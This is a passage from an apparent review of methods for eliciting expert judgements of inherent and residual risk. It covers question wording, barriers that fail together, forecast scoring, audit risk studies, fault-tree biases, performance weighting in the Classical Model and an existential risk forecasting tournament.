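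A question about mitigated risk must specify the measures precisely, because one name can cover several. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed, which can mean breastfeeding for weeks or months, with or without other food. Mothers who start because of a programme may continue for a different length of time from mothers who chose to start, so the effect on their babies' weight may differ too. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects to pushing this demand for precision too far. It discusses Hernán and Taubman's argument that the effect of lower body weight on mortality is undefined until someone specifies how people lose the weight, since exercise and liposuction may have different effects. It objects that, on this view, obesity could no longer count as a cause of death.

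The objection matters little for residual risk, because a mitigation is already an action. Inherent risk is harder to define because "no controls" describes a state, like obesity, that can arise in many ways. A plant that never had emergency cooling would have a different design and more cautious operators than a plant whose cooling somebody switched off this morning.

A question about mitigated risk must specify the coverage and compliance that experts should assume. Suppose a measure halves the risk wherever people follow it, but the rule covers 60% of sites and 80% of those comply. If the sites are otherwise alike, 76% of the original risk remains. An expert who assumes full coverage and compliance will say 50%. Medical researchers face this problem when patients stop or switch treatment during a trial. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*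 recommends that researchers separate departures they want to remove from the analysis and departures that are part of the normal course of treatment. A regulator who wants to know what a rule will achieve should include lapses in compliance, while an engineer comparing two designs may want to leave them out.

**Time.** The question must specify when the measure starts and the period over which harm is counted. Karger and colleagues point out that anyone asked in March 2020 about a mask mandate in March 2021 would have had to average the mandate's effect over every course the epidemic might take in between. Counting harm over a longer period also raises the total risk. In the threat example, an annual risk of 0.28% with the measure becomes about 2.7% over ten years if the threat level stays the same.

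**Comparison case.** "No intervention" usually means the world as it would otherwise develop, which Didelez calls the natural course. In the threat example, governments adopt the measure on their own in 24% of cases, and the risk in the natural course is 0.39%. Imposing the measure everywhere cuts the risk by 29% compared with the natural course, and by 50% compared with a world in which nobody has it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline includes some chance that the government will adopt the policy later. They suggest also asking what happens if the policy does not take effect immediately, but that question still allows for later adoption unless the wording excludes it.

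**Response.** Analysts often add "all else equal" to a question. The phrase should hold fixed whatever leads people to adopt the measure, but not the measure's effects. Pearl and colleagues describe a drug that changes patients' blood pressure. Researchers who compare only patients with the same blood pressure after treatment will misjudge the drug's effect, because they hold constant something the drug was supposed to change. An expert who holds behaviour constant makes the same mistake, leaving out attackers who adapt and risk compensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. If a barrier stops 90% of attacks but attackers try twice as often, 20% of the original harm remains instead of 10%. Forcing people to adopt a measure may also change their behaviour. Pearl and colleagues note that a drug might work differently on someone forced to take it against religious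 objections, and say the model should include such side effects.

**Harms.** A single question about "harm" would have hidden the gap between deaths and injuries in the sprinkler data. The measure of harm must also make sense with and without the mitigation. Didelez mentions studies of malformations at birth, where researchers must decide how to handle pregnancies that end in miscarriage. Average damage per accident has a similar problem, because a safeguard that prevents only small accidents raises the average for those that remain.

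### Two risks, a ratio or a chain of barriers

After specifying the mitigations, the analyst must choose which quantity to ask for. The most direct choice is the risk without the mitigations and the risk with them. Both are frequencies that someone could in principle observe, and many methodologists want elicited quantities to be observable. *Review of SEE guidelines* compares guidelines for structured expert elicitation (SEE). Five of them recommend asking for observable quantities, three recommend asking for frequencies, and two advise against asking for probabilities.

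The weakness of this approach is that the two answers share most of their uncertainty. Suppose an expert is sure that a measure halves the risk but has little idea how large the risk is. The expert gives ranges of 0.1% to 10% without the measure and 0.05% to 5% with it. An analyst who sees only the ranges could conclude that the measure might cut the risk 200-fold or multiply it by 50, although the expert believes neither.

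The ratio R(M)/R(0) captures what this expert knows, but it gives the residual risk only if somebody also supplies the inherent risk. The ratio may also differ between situations. Suppose the measure in the threat example removed 90% of the risk under a low threat but only 10% under a high one. An expert thinking of the usual case, the low threat, would say that 10% of the risk remains. But imposing the measure everywhere would reduce the risk from 0.56% to about 0.38%, so 67% would remain, because most of the danger comes from the less common high-threat case. Analysts who use ratios should therefore ask for a separate one for each threat level.

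The analyst can also ask how often the initiating event happens and how often each barrier fails, then multiply the answers. This is called decomposition. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) tested when it helps. The researchers recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year. Some estimated the total directly, while others estimated its components, which the researchers then multiplied.

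Decomposition usually helped with the six very large quantities, each more than three million. Direct guesses about car accidents were typically wrong by a factor of 93, and decomposed estimates by a factor of 1.9. Decomposition mostly made estimates worse for the four small quantities. For yearly immigration from Argentina, the error rose from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47. MacGregor and Armstrong report a 20-fold improvement for the large quantities, but they subtracted one error factor from the other. Dividing them gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

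They expected decomposition to help with very small numbers too, such as the chance of dying of botulism, but none of their ten questions was about a small probability, and the participants were not specialists. The case for decomposing residual risk therefore rests mainly on their reasoning that people lack intuition for extreme numbers and do better with components of ordinary size. For example, a failure rate of 1 in 100 is easier to think about than an accident rate of 1 in 100,000 years.

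The reasoning holds only if the components are easier to estimate than the total and their errors are not all in the same direction. Multiplying two components that are each 20% too high gives a total 44% too high, since 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If an expert underestimates the failure probability of each of three barriers by a factor of three, the estimated residual risk is 27 times too low.

### Barriers that fail together

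Multiplying the components can also give a wrong result when every component is right. Suppose an initiating event, such as a loss of power, happens 0.1 times a year and causes a severe accident only if two barriers both fail. Each barrier fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the frequency of accidents is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year

Now suppose that 10% of each barrier's failures have a cause that disables both barriers at once, such as a mistake that the same technician makes on both. The chance of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The chance that the barriers fail separately is 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The frequency of accidents becomes

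0.1 × (0.001 + 0.000081) ≈ 0.000108 a year

which is about eleven times higher, although each barrier still fails 1 time in 100. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and they call the shared fraction, here 10%, the beta factor. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides, explain that it matters because it can defeat redundancy, the practice of installing several barriers in case one fails. The next table shows what a third barrier of the same kind would add, if the shared cause disables all three.

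| Share of failures in common | Two barriers: one accident in | Three barriers: one accident in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 years | 10 million years |
| 1% | about 50,000 years | about 99,000 years |
| 10% | about 9,300 years | about 10,000 years |

The third barrier makes accidents a hundred times rarer if the barriers fail independently, but only about 7% rarer if 10% of each barrier's failures are shared by all three. In the second case, the estimate of residual risk depends almost entirely on that shared fraction, called the beta factor, which an analyst won't learn by asking only about single barriers.

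When staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assess how much a fault in a plant's performance has added to its risk, a higher potential for common-cause failure often accounts for a substantial part of the increase. But NRC staff and Idaho National Laboratory warn in a report that uncertainties in the current models may in some cases lead analysts to overstate this potential. The models usually group components that resemble one another in manufacturer, maintenance or environment, and analysts must judge which components belong together.

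In practice, the analyst can ask experts about the barriers in sequence. The analyst first asks how often barrier one fails once the initiating event has happened, because an earthquake that cuts the power may also damage the barrier. The analyst then asks how often barrier two fails when the event has happened and barrier one has failed. In the example, the correct answer to this second question is about 1 in 9, but an expert who considers barrier two alone will say 1 in 100. This wording at least makes the expert think about shared causes, though the studies that Hanea and Nane cite suggest that people who estimate single quantities well may be worse at judging such links.

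### Forecasts that nobody can score

Even a fully specified question may have an answer that nobody can check. Analysts score a probability by comparing it with what happened. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. It is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that it rewards honesty, as the Classical Model's weights are meant to do. But a forecast that assumes a safeguard can't be scored this way if nobody installs the safeguard, because there is no outcome to compare it with.

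Scoring only the forecasts whose condition comes true creates bad incentives if the forecasts influence the decision. Suppose a regulator will choose the safeguard with the lower forecast risk, and an expert understands safeguard A much better than safeguard B. The expert can expect a better score if the regulator chooses A, and so has a reason to exaggerate the risk under B. If the regulator then chooses A, the exaggerated forecast is never tested. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that "pick the best" rules do not always reward honest forecasts, whatever the scoring formula. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm in which a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by bringing about the worse choice. Safety experts often have a stake, for instance because they work for the manufacturer. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested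 Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules under which such experts still do best by forecasting honestly.

One remedy is to leave the decision partly to chance. If every option has some probability of being chosen, the analyst can divide each score by that probability, so that a forecast about an option with a 5% chance counts twenty times as much when that option is chosen. Forecasters then get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Choosing at random also removes the link between how serious a threat is and whether a mitigation is adopted. But the decision maker must sometimes choose an option that looks worse, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out. A health ministry might introduce a programme in randomly chosen districts first, but no nuclear regulator will make decisions about emergency cooling at random.

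*Proxy Forecasting* proposes scoring experts on something observable that stands in for the consequences of each option. For a safeguard, this proxy might be how often it fails in tests. The scores then no longer depend on which option is chosen, so the decision maker can choose the best one. Proxies also help with rare harms, where a forecast is hard to score even if its condition comes true. After a year without a catastrophe, forecasts of 0.28% and 0.56% have Brier scores of about 0.000008 and 0.00003, where zero is perfect, so the score barely separates two experts who disagree by a factor of two. But a good forecast of test failures is useful only if the tests resemble real emergencies, which remains a matter of judgement.

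Karger and colleagues suggest reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn a prize for predicting the forecasts of another group. If the others are known to be accurate and careful, the best way to predict them is to work out the right answer. But if everyone expects the others to write down zero without thinking, forecasters can win the prize by writing zero too. Karger and colleagues show that this cannot happen if the forecasters know that at least one of them always works hard and expect hard work to lead everyone to the same answer. *Carroll Mechanisms* likewise concludes that markets which settle without observing an outcome are truthful only if the traders share a common prior, meaning they start from the same beliefs and differ only in the information they receive.

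Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases, a few weeks ahead. They offered one group prizes for accuracy, another prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments), and a third no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, the first two groups did equally well and both beat the third. When the measure also included the forecasters' ranges, the first group did slightly better than the second.

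In another trial, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated the effects of pandemic policies without contact between the teams. Their rankings of the policies correlated at 0.83. Of the 19 participants who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed.

These results are encouraging, but the superforecasters in the experiment with ten quantities were competing for prizes for accuracy on outcomes that everyone would soon see, so the people trying to match them had reason to be accurate too. Questions about untried safeguards lack this advantage. When nobody will ever see the outcome, each group has only the other group to match, and both will score well if both trust a safeguard too much.

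## Whether experts can separate a risk from its controls

Auditing standards require auditors to judge, before testing a company's accounts, how likely a serious error would be without internal controls, such as a second signature on payments or a monthly check against the bank statement. Auditors then judge the controls. Few other professions make both judgements so routinely, so studies of auditors directly test whether people can separate a risk from its controls.

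### The audit risk model

Auditors combine these judgements in a formula called the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts containing a material misstatement, which is an error or fraud large enough to mislead people who rely on the accounts. Inherent risk is the chance that such a misstatement would arise without controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests then miss it. If M stands for the company's controls, inherent risk is R(0) and control risk is the ratio R(M)/R(0). Their product is the residual risk R(M), which auditors call the risk of material misstatement.

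Auditors use the formula to decide how much testing to do. Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%, and estimates inherent risk at 60% and control risk at 30%. The risk of material misstatement is then 18%, and the auditor's tests may miss up to 0.05/0.18, or about 28%, of such misstatements.

Critics object that multiplying the three risks treats them as independent. The multiplication is also valid for dependent risks, provided that each factor takes the earlier ones into account. Control risk then has to mean the chance that a company's controls fail, given the misstatements that tend to arise there. Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000) gives the example of two firms with identical controls, one of which is inherently riskier. An auditor who looks only at the controls will give both firms the same control risk, but the riskier firm should get a higher one. For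 instance, if the controls catch each misstatement with a probability of 90%, a firm with one misstatement has a 10% chance that something gets through, and a firm with five has a chance of 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

Controls can also change the inherent risk. A bookkeeper who knows that someone will check the ledger may take more care. Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, note that the model does not account for this preventive effect. Aggressive managers may also both inflate the sales figures and override the controls, much as a single cause can disable two barriers in a plant.

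### What auditors do in practice

In 1993 William Waller published an analysis of about 5,000 risk assessments from the working papers of 215 KPMG Peat Marwick audits. The auditors had to rate inherent and control risk for every "assertion" about an account, meaning a specific claim such as that the listed stock really exists. Waller found no significant association between the two ratings, but this is weak evidence that the auditors could separate the two risks. In most cases they had set control risk at the maximum, probably because this saved them the work of testing the controls. When one rating hardly varies, it is hard to tell from the data whether it depends on the other.

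Messier and Austen gave 124 senior auditors and managers eight cases that varied in four inherent risk factors and in the results of control tests. Both kinds of information affected the ratings of both inherent risk and control risk, and the two ratings were positively correlated. Messier and Austen conclude that auditors know the risks are dependent and take this into account. But inherent risk is by definition the risk without controls, so it is odd that the control results affected it. An auditor could reason that a failed control suggests careless management, which would make errors more likely with or without controls. Auditors who had failed to disregard the controls when rating inherent risk would also produce this correlation.

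In *The Audit Risk Model*, Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler (2000) had experienced auditors assess risks one after another. Adding an auditor's earlier assessment to a statistical model, after the other predictors, substantially improved its prediction of the later one. The researchers see this as a defence of practitioners, because the audit risk model requires control risk to take inherent risk into account. They also argue that auditors need not set inherent risk at the maximum as a precaution. However, the result does not show that auditors adjust by the right amount. Earlier assessments would also help predict later ones if some auditors rated every risk high because of a general impression of the client.

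The clearest evidence of a failure to separate the two risks comes from Miller, Cipriano and Ramsay (2012), who surveyed and interviewed practising auditors for *Do auditors assess inherent risk as if there are no controls?* If an auditor starts by assuming there are no controls, learning about the controls can only lower the estimated risk or leave it unchanged. An auditor who raises the estimate after learning of a weak control must therefore have assumed that the control worked. The study found that auditors do appear to assume some working controls, and that they may raise the risk of material misstatement when they learn of deficiencies. This conflicts with the definitions of all three standard setters that the study considered. The standard setters may have contributed to the confusion, because their guidance also suggests combining the two risks into one. The study was small and covered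 few risk factors, but Shailer, Wade and colleagues (1998) had also found, in *Inherent risk and indicative factors*, that a third of the senior auditors they studied in Sydney, Kuala Lumpur and Auckland assessed the two risks jointly.

If an estimate of inherent risk already assumes some controls, those controls are counted twice. In the 5% example above, suppose the auditor puts inherent risk at 30% instead of 60% because they assume ordinary controls are in place. Multiplying by the control risk of 30% gives a residual risk of 9%, half the correct figure. The auditor would then accept tests that miss 56% of misstatements instead of 28%.

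The four main studies are compatible. Auditors probably picture the company as it normally runs, with its managers and routine checks, and adjust from there. If so, varying the evidence about controls should affect both ratings, as Messier and Austen found, and bad news about controls should raise the estimate, as Miller and colleagues found. The earlier rating should also help predict the later one. Waller's null result fits too, since his auditors had mostly not used the control rating to express a judgement. However, this explanation goes beyond the data, because no study recorded what the auditors were imagining.

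The studies also had no measure of the true inherent risk. Waller came closest, because the KPMG files recorded whether the auditors had found a misstatement larger than they could tolerate. Inherent risk ratings were positively but weakly correlated with these discoveries, and the correlation was considerably stronger for the most important assertion in each account. Auditors seemed to think about that assertion and give the others the same ratings. But the companies had controls, so the files include only misstatements that the controls missed and the auditors caught. An auditor could rank companies correctly on this measure and still badly misjudge how much risk there would be without controls. A real test would need something like a simulated accounting office where researchers could switch off the controls and count the errors.

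### Causes missing from the list

To imagine a risk without its controls, or with only some of them, an expert has to think of the ways things can go wrong. Engineers set these out in a fault tree, a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice missing branches.

Their tree listed reasons a car might not start. In one experiment, experienced garage mechanics saw branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". They imagined 100 cars that would not start and divided them among the branches. Other mechanics saw a tree without three of the named branches. They should have put all the cases belonging to those three in "all other problems", but that category grew by only half that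 amount. If the missing branches accounted for 40 cases, for example, about 20 would have gone to the remaining named branches. College students made an even larger error.

People also judged a branch more important when Fischhoff and colleagues split it into two. Adding detail to the whole tree, or to some branches, had only small effects, so a more detailed diagram does not make up for a missing branch.

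*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) later found that the error came mainly from availability, which means that people give too little weight to causes that do not come to mind. Ambiguity about which branch a cause belonged to added to the error. Russo and Kolzow also tested whether the error arose because people reasonably trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. They varied the credibility of the story that came with the tree and found that it explained none of the error.

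*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully for the missing branches. Asking for a long list of causes can make the problem worse, because people who had to think of more causes gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who had to think of fewer. The less knowledgeable seemed to take the difficulty of the task as a sign that other causes were rare, while the more knowledgeable relied on the causes they had recalled.

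### Unpacking a category

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results with *Support Theory* (1994), in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. A person weighs the support s, or strength of evidence, for a hypothesis H against the support for its alternative A:

judged probability of H = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Listing the possibilities a description contains, known as unpacking, usually increases its support. Suppose "the safeguard fails" has support 1 and "the safeguard works" has support 9, which gives a 10% chance of failure. An analyst then replaces the first description with three specific ways of failing, each with support 0.8, without adding any evidence. The total support for failure becomes 2.4, and the judged chance rises to 2.4/11.4, or about 21%.

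Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this effect in doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last category 50% on average. The other half saw the same list with appendicitis and two other diagnoses added. They gave the three additions and "none of the above" a combined 69%, although these cover the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". The first group gave gastroenteritis a probability of 31%, and the second gave it 16%.

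The effect can also change decisions. Medical students read about a patient with fever and a headache, and were all told that many diagnoses were possible. When the text named only sinusitis as an example, 20% would have ordered a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also named four other, more serious conditions.

A longer list does not necessarily give a better estimate, because naming an outcome can make it seem too likely. Redelmeier and colleagues also asked 52 doctors in Tel Aviv about a man who had had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying within a year of leaving, living one to ten years, or living longer. The average answers added up to 164%, and each was higher than the frequency in the medical literature.

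Random error could produce the same pattern without anybody forgetting anything, according to *Surprisingly Rational* (2012). Suppose people estimate a probability by recalling cases, and misclassify each case with probability d. If the true probability is P, the average estimate will be

P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = P + d(1 − 2P)

If d is 5%, people will on average judge a 10% risk to be 14%. If an analyst splits that risk into five paths of 2% each, the average estimate for each path is 6.8%, for a total of 34%. The judged chances of an event and its opposite still add up to 100%, as Redelmeier and colleagues found when they asked medical students about surviving and dying.

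Whether an analyst should list more causes therefore depends on why the effect occurs. A longer list corrects the estimate if people forget causes, but inflates it if their errors are random. Forgetting and random error probably both contribute, by amounts that depend on the question. The estimate also depends on which examples are listed. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that listing typical examples of a category had no effect on its judged probability, while listing atypical ones lowered it. A panel that hears mostly about unusual accidents may therefore underestimate the overall chance of an accident.

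### Failure paths that a list of mitigations leaves out

As argued in the last section, a question about residual risk must list the mitigations. The fault-tree experiments suggest that this has a drawback. Each mitigation reminds the expert of the danger it is meant to stop, but the list omits dangers that have no mitigation, just as a pruned fault tree omits branches.

Suppose a disaster can happen in five mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of 2%. The planned measures cut the probability of three by 90% and don't affect the other two. An expert estimates the three listed paths correctly but, like the mechanics, gives the other two only half their proper weight.

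| | Without the measures | With the measures | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three listed paths | 6% | 0.6% | 10% |
| Two unlisted paths | 4% | 4% | 100% |
| True total | 10% | 4.6% | 46% |
| Expert's total | 8% | 2.6% | about 33% |

The expert underestimates inherent risk by a fifth and residual risk by more than two fifths, so the errors do not cancel in the ratio R(M)/R(0). The unlisted paths make up a larger part of the risk after mitigation than before, so forgetting them makes the mitigations look more effective than they are. The better the listed measures work, the larger the fraction by which the expert underestimates residual risk, because the unlisted paths account for more of what remains.

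Adding a line for "any other cause" helps only a little. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* shows that people who divide 100% among categories lean towards equal shares, perhaps because they start from equal shares and adjust too little. An expert who did this would start "any other cause" at 20% on a list of five lines, but at 10% if the analyst split the four named causes into nine, although nothing about the other causes has changed. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a related experiment, also supports this tendency but found that it depended more on context than expected.

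Analysts can at least ask experts to list the failure paths before showing them any mitigations. They can then describe protected and unprotected paths in equal detail, following Redelmeier and colleagues' advice to compare possibilities at similar levels of specificity. They can also give half the panel a short list of paths and the other half a long one. If experts with the short list estimate a residual risk of 1% and those with the long list estimate 5%, the decision maker should see both numbers, since neither is clearly right. These steps don't help with a path that no expert has thought of.

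### From company accounts to catastrophes

Unlike experts on catastrophic risk, auditors have a written definition of inherent risk and often return to the same client. Journal of Accountancy's *Gauging risk assessment and response processes* (2020) describes a survey in which 83 auditors reported on risks from recent audits, and almost all of those risks had already come up in the previous year's audit. If auditors still account for controls when they judge inherent risk, experts who have to imagine a nuclear industry without safety rules will probably do so too. Similarly, if mechanics overlook causes even though every week they see cars that won't start, experts on catastrophes probably will too, because nobody has comparable experience of catastrophes.

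Auditors may also make separation look harder than it is. They can be careless about it because they can check the accounts directly. The auditors in the survey identified controls for about 70% of the risks but planned to rely on them for only 30%, and they ran their own tests for 154 of 156 risks. Safety analysts usually have no such second check, so they may take more care. Many of a company's controls, such as the approval of invoices, are also part of its ordinary work, so it is hard to imagine the company without them. An engineer can easily picture a building without its sprinklers or backup generator, because these are separate objects.

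How the question divides the task probably matters more than the profession of the person answering. The auditors' difficulties are a reason to follow the FAIR Institute's advice to start from the current risk and imagine removing named controls rather than all of them. The audit studies provide little evidence about adding a measure, since the auditors were judging controls that companies already had. They provide even less about very small probabilities, because a large misstatement is an ordinary event in auditing. Someone who can tell a 30% risk from a 60% one may be unable to tell one in ten thousand from one in a million.

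## How accurate experts are on questions with known answers

Experts rarely find out whether a very small probability they stated was right. For decades, though, analysts have checked experts' answers to more ordinary questions against the true answers. The largest record comes from the Classical Model's seed questions.

### The Classical Model's record

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 studies carried out since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions. About three quarters of the experts failed the test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) found that 133 of 516 experts passed. This is a poor result, given that the test is lenient with so few seed questions. Still, most panels had one or two experts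 who passed, and the best expert's score was usually at least 10,000 times the worst expert's.

The true failure rate may be lower, because the test assumes that the answers to different seed questions are independent, when they often share a cause. If ten questions ask about economic growth in ten countries, one unexpected recession will push all ten answers down, and an expert with reasonable ranges will fail. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) simulated perfectly calibrated experts and found that the standard test could reject up to 68% of them, when it should reject 5%. In three real studies of politics and economics, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

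The worst experts would still fail after a correction of this size. In the earlier example, an expert whose 90% ranges missed 11 of 20 answers scored 0.000014. If those 20 questions counted as only ten independent ones, the score would rise to about 0.006, still a clear failure. The correction matters more for the weights. When Calleo applied moderate corrections to 45 published studies, more than 5% of the weight moved between experts in 29% to 44% of the studies.

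### Whether weighting by performance helps

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weighting with equal weighting in 33 of these studies. When they scored both on the seed questions used to set the weights, performance weighting scored better in 32. This is weak evidence, because a method that picks the experts who did best on some questions should do well on those same questions.

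The decision analyst Robert Clemen was the first to test the method on questions that had no part in setting the weights. He left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and scored the new combination on the missing question. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, but a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in five. Two other critics, Lin and Cheng, found a significant advantage for performance weighting in 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

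Cooke replies that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts did equally well, so each gets half the weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the other nine tosses favour the first expert by four to one. The combined chance of tails falls to 32%, and the analyst scores this forecast on the missing tail. Leaving out a head likewise lowers the chance of heads to 32%. The forecast therefore always leans away from the toss used to score it, although it would lean the right way on about half of new tosses. Colson and Cooke also report large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's figures and those from the standard software.

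Colson and Cooke instead used 80% of each study's seed questions to set the weights and the remaining 20% to score the combinations, averaging over all possible splits. Performance weighting scored better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 studies, and performance weighting scored better in 42.

The gain from performance weighting came from narrower ranges, not from better calibration. Statistical accuracy averaged 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, and a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. In the 33 earlier studies, performance weighting roughly doubled the information score, which means the ranges were about half as wide. A regulator who worries mainly about the upper end of the range may not want to give up any accuracy for narrower ranges.

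The weights in any one study can also be unstable. A study of melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, which can be split in 560 ways. Eight experts received weight in at least one split, and for seven of them it ranged from 0 to 100% across the splits. The results therefore support the method on average but don't show that a particular panel's weights are right. The method also depends on the panel including a good expert. In studies where the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, the performance-weighted combination scored 2.1 times as high as the equally weighted one, compared with 1.2 times in the other studies. Most of this evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators, though they have published the data.

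### Whether some experts are really better

Equal weighting makes sense if experts' scores differ only by luck, for instance because someone was tired or happened to get questions that suited them. Cooke and colleagues call this the random expert hypothesis, and they tested it by scrambling the panels. For each seed question, they distributed the real experts' answers at random among imaginary experts, so each imaginary expert had a mixture of different people's answers. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 panels. If the hypothesis is true, a real panel should look like a typical scrambled one.

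Scrambling changes the scores because it mixes the assessments of good and poor experts. Suppose a panel has two experts and 20 seed questions. The true answers fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 times in the first expert's four intervals, for a perfect score of 1, and 5, 5, 5 and 5 times in the second expert's, for a score of about 0.0001. The panel's average is 0.5. A typical scramble gives both imaginary experts counts of 3, 7, 7 and 3, and each scores about 0.10.

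The real panel's average score was above the scrambled median in 42 of the 49 studies. In 20 studies it was in the top 5% of the scrambled results, compared with the two or three studies expected by chance. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis may hold in about a fifth of panels but fails overall. Some experts are therefore consistently better than their colleagues at stating ranges for seed questions. The test uses only seed questions, so it does not resolve Bolger and Rowe's doubt about whether this skill carries over to other questions.

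### Averaging best guesses

Many surveys ask experts only for a best guess and then average the answers. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues against this because the errors of such guesses are so fat-tailed that their average may never converge, however many forecasts an analyst collects. He finds that adding experts or making the panel more diverse makes averaged guesses worse, but improves the panel's statistical accuracy when experts give probability distributions instead.

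In a study at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. Cooke and colleagues report that the average of the experts' medians was 533, but that the median of their combined distributions was close to 200, whether the experts were weighted equally or by performance. One very high guess can raise an average by any amount, but in an equally weighted combination of 48 distributions it affects only one forty-eighth of the probability.

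Across the 49 studies, averaging the experts' medians gave errors only about 1.5 times as large on a typical question as taking the median of the equally weighted distribution. But Cooke's 2025 paper reports that the mean error was about 1,470 times the true value with averaged medians, compared with 3.8 times with equally weighted distributions and 2.2 times with performance-weighted ones. A few very large errors account for the contrast. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* reports fat-tailed errors in 73 other collections of data, with more than 169,000 estimates.

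The claim that larger panels do worse has less support. In 2025 Cooke found only a weak correlation between panel size and error. He also pointed out that averaged medians did far worse in 40 panels of at least ten experts than in the 49 studies, which include smaller panels. But a few misses can produce such a difference if errors have fat tails, and one forecast in the larger panels was wrong by eight orders of magnitude.

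For residual risk, the warning applies to quantities such as deaths per year or a pump's failure rate. It does not apply in the same way to the probability of a single event. If an expert gives a 2% chance that a dam will fail next year, the whole distribution is 2% on failure and 98% on no failure, so averaging several experts' probabilities is the same as averaging their distributions.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

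Few of these seed questions were about catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament addressed them more directly. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast events over the next few years and estimated long-run risks, including human extinction by 2100. The tournament rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

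By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
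| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

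Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The group medians were considerably more accurate than individuals, but there is only weak evidence that they were more accurate than the no-change rule, and no evidence that they were more accurate than the trend rule.

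The institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. The accuracy scores are therefore limited evidence of how well forecasters can estimate catastrophic risk, because a forecaster who always predicts no catastrophe will have an excellent record until one happens.

The institute also compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Giving more weight to participants with better short-run records would probably change the tournament's long-run estimates little.

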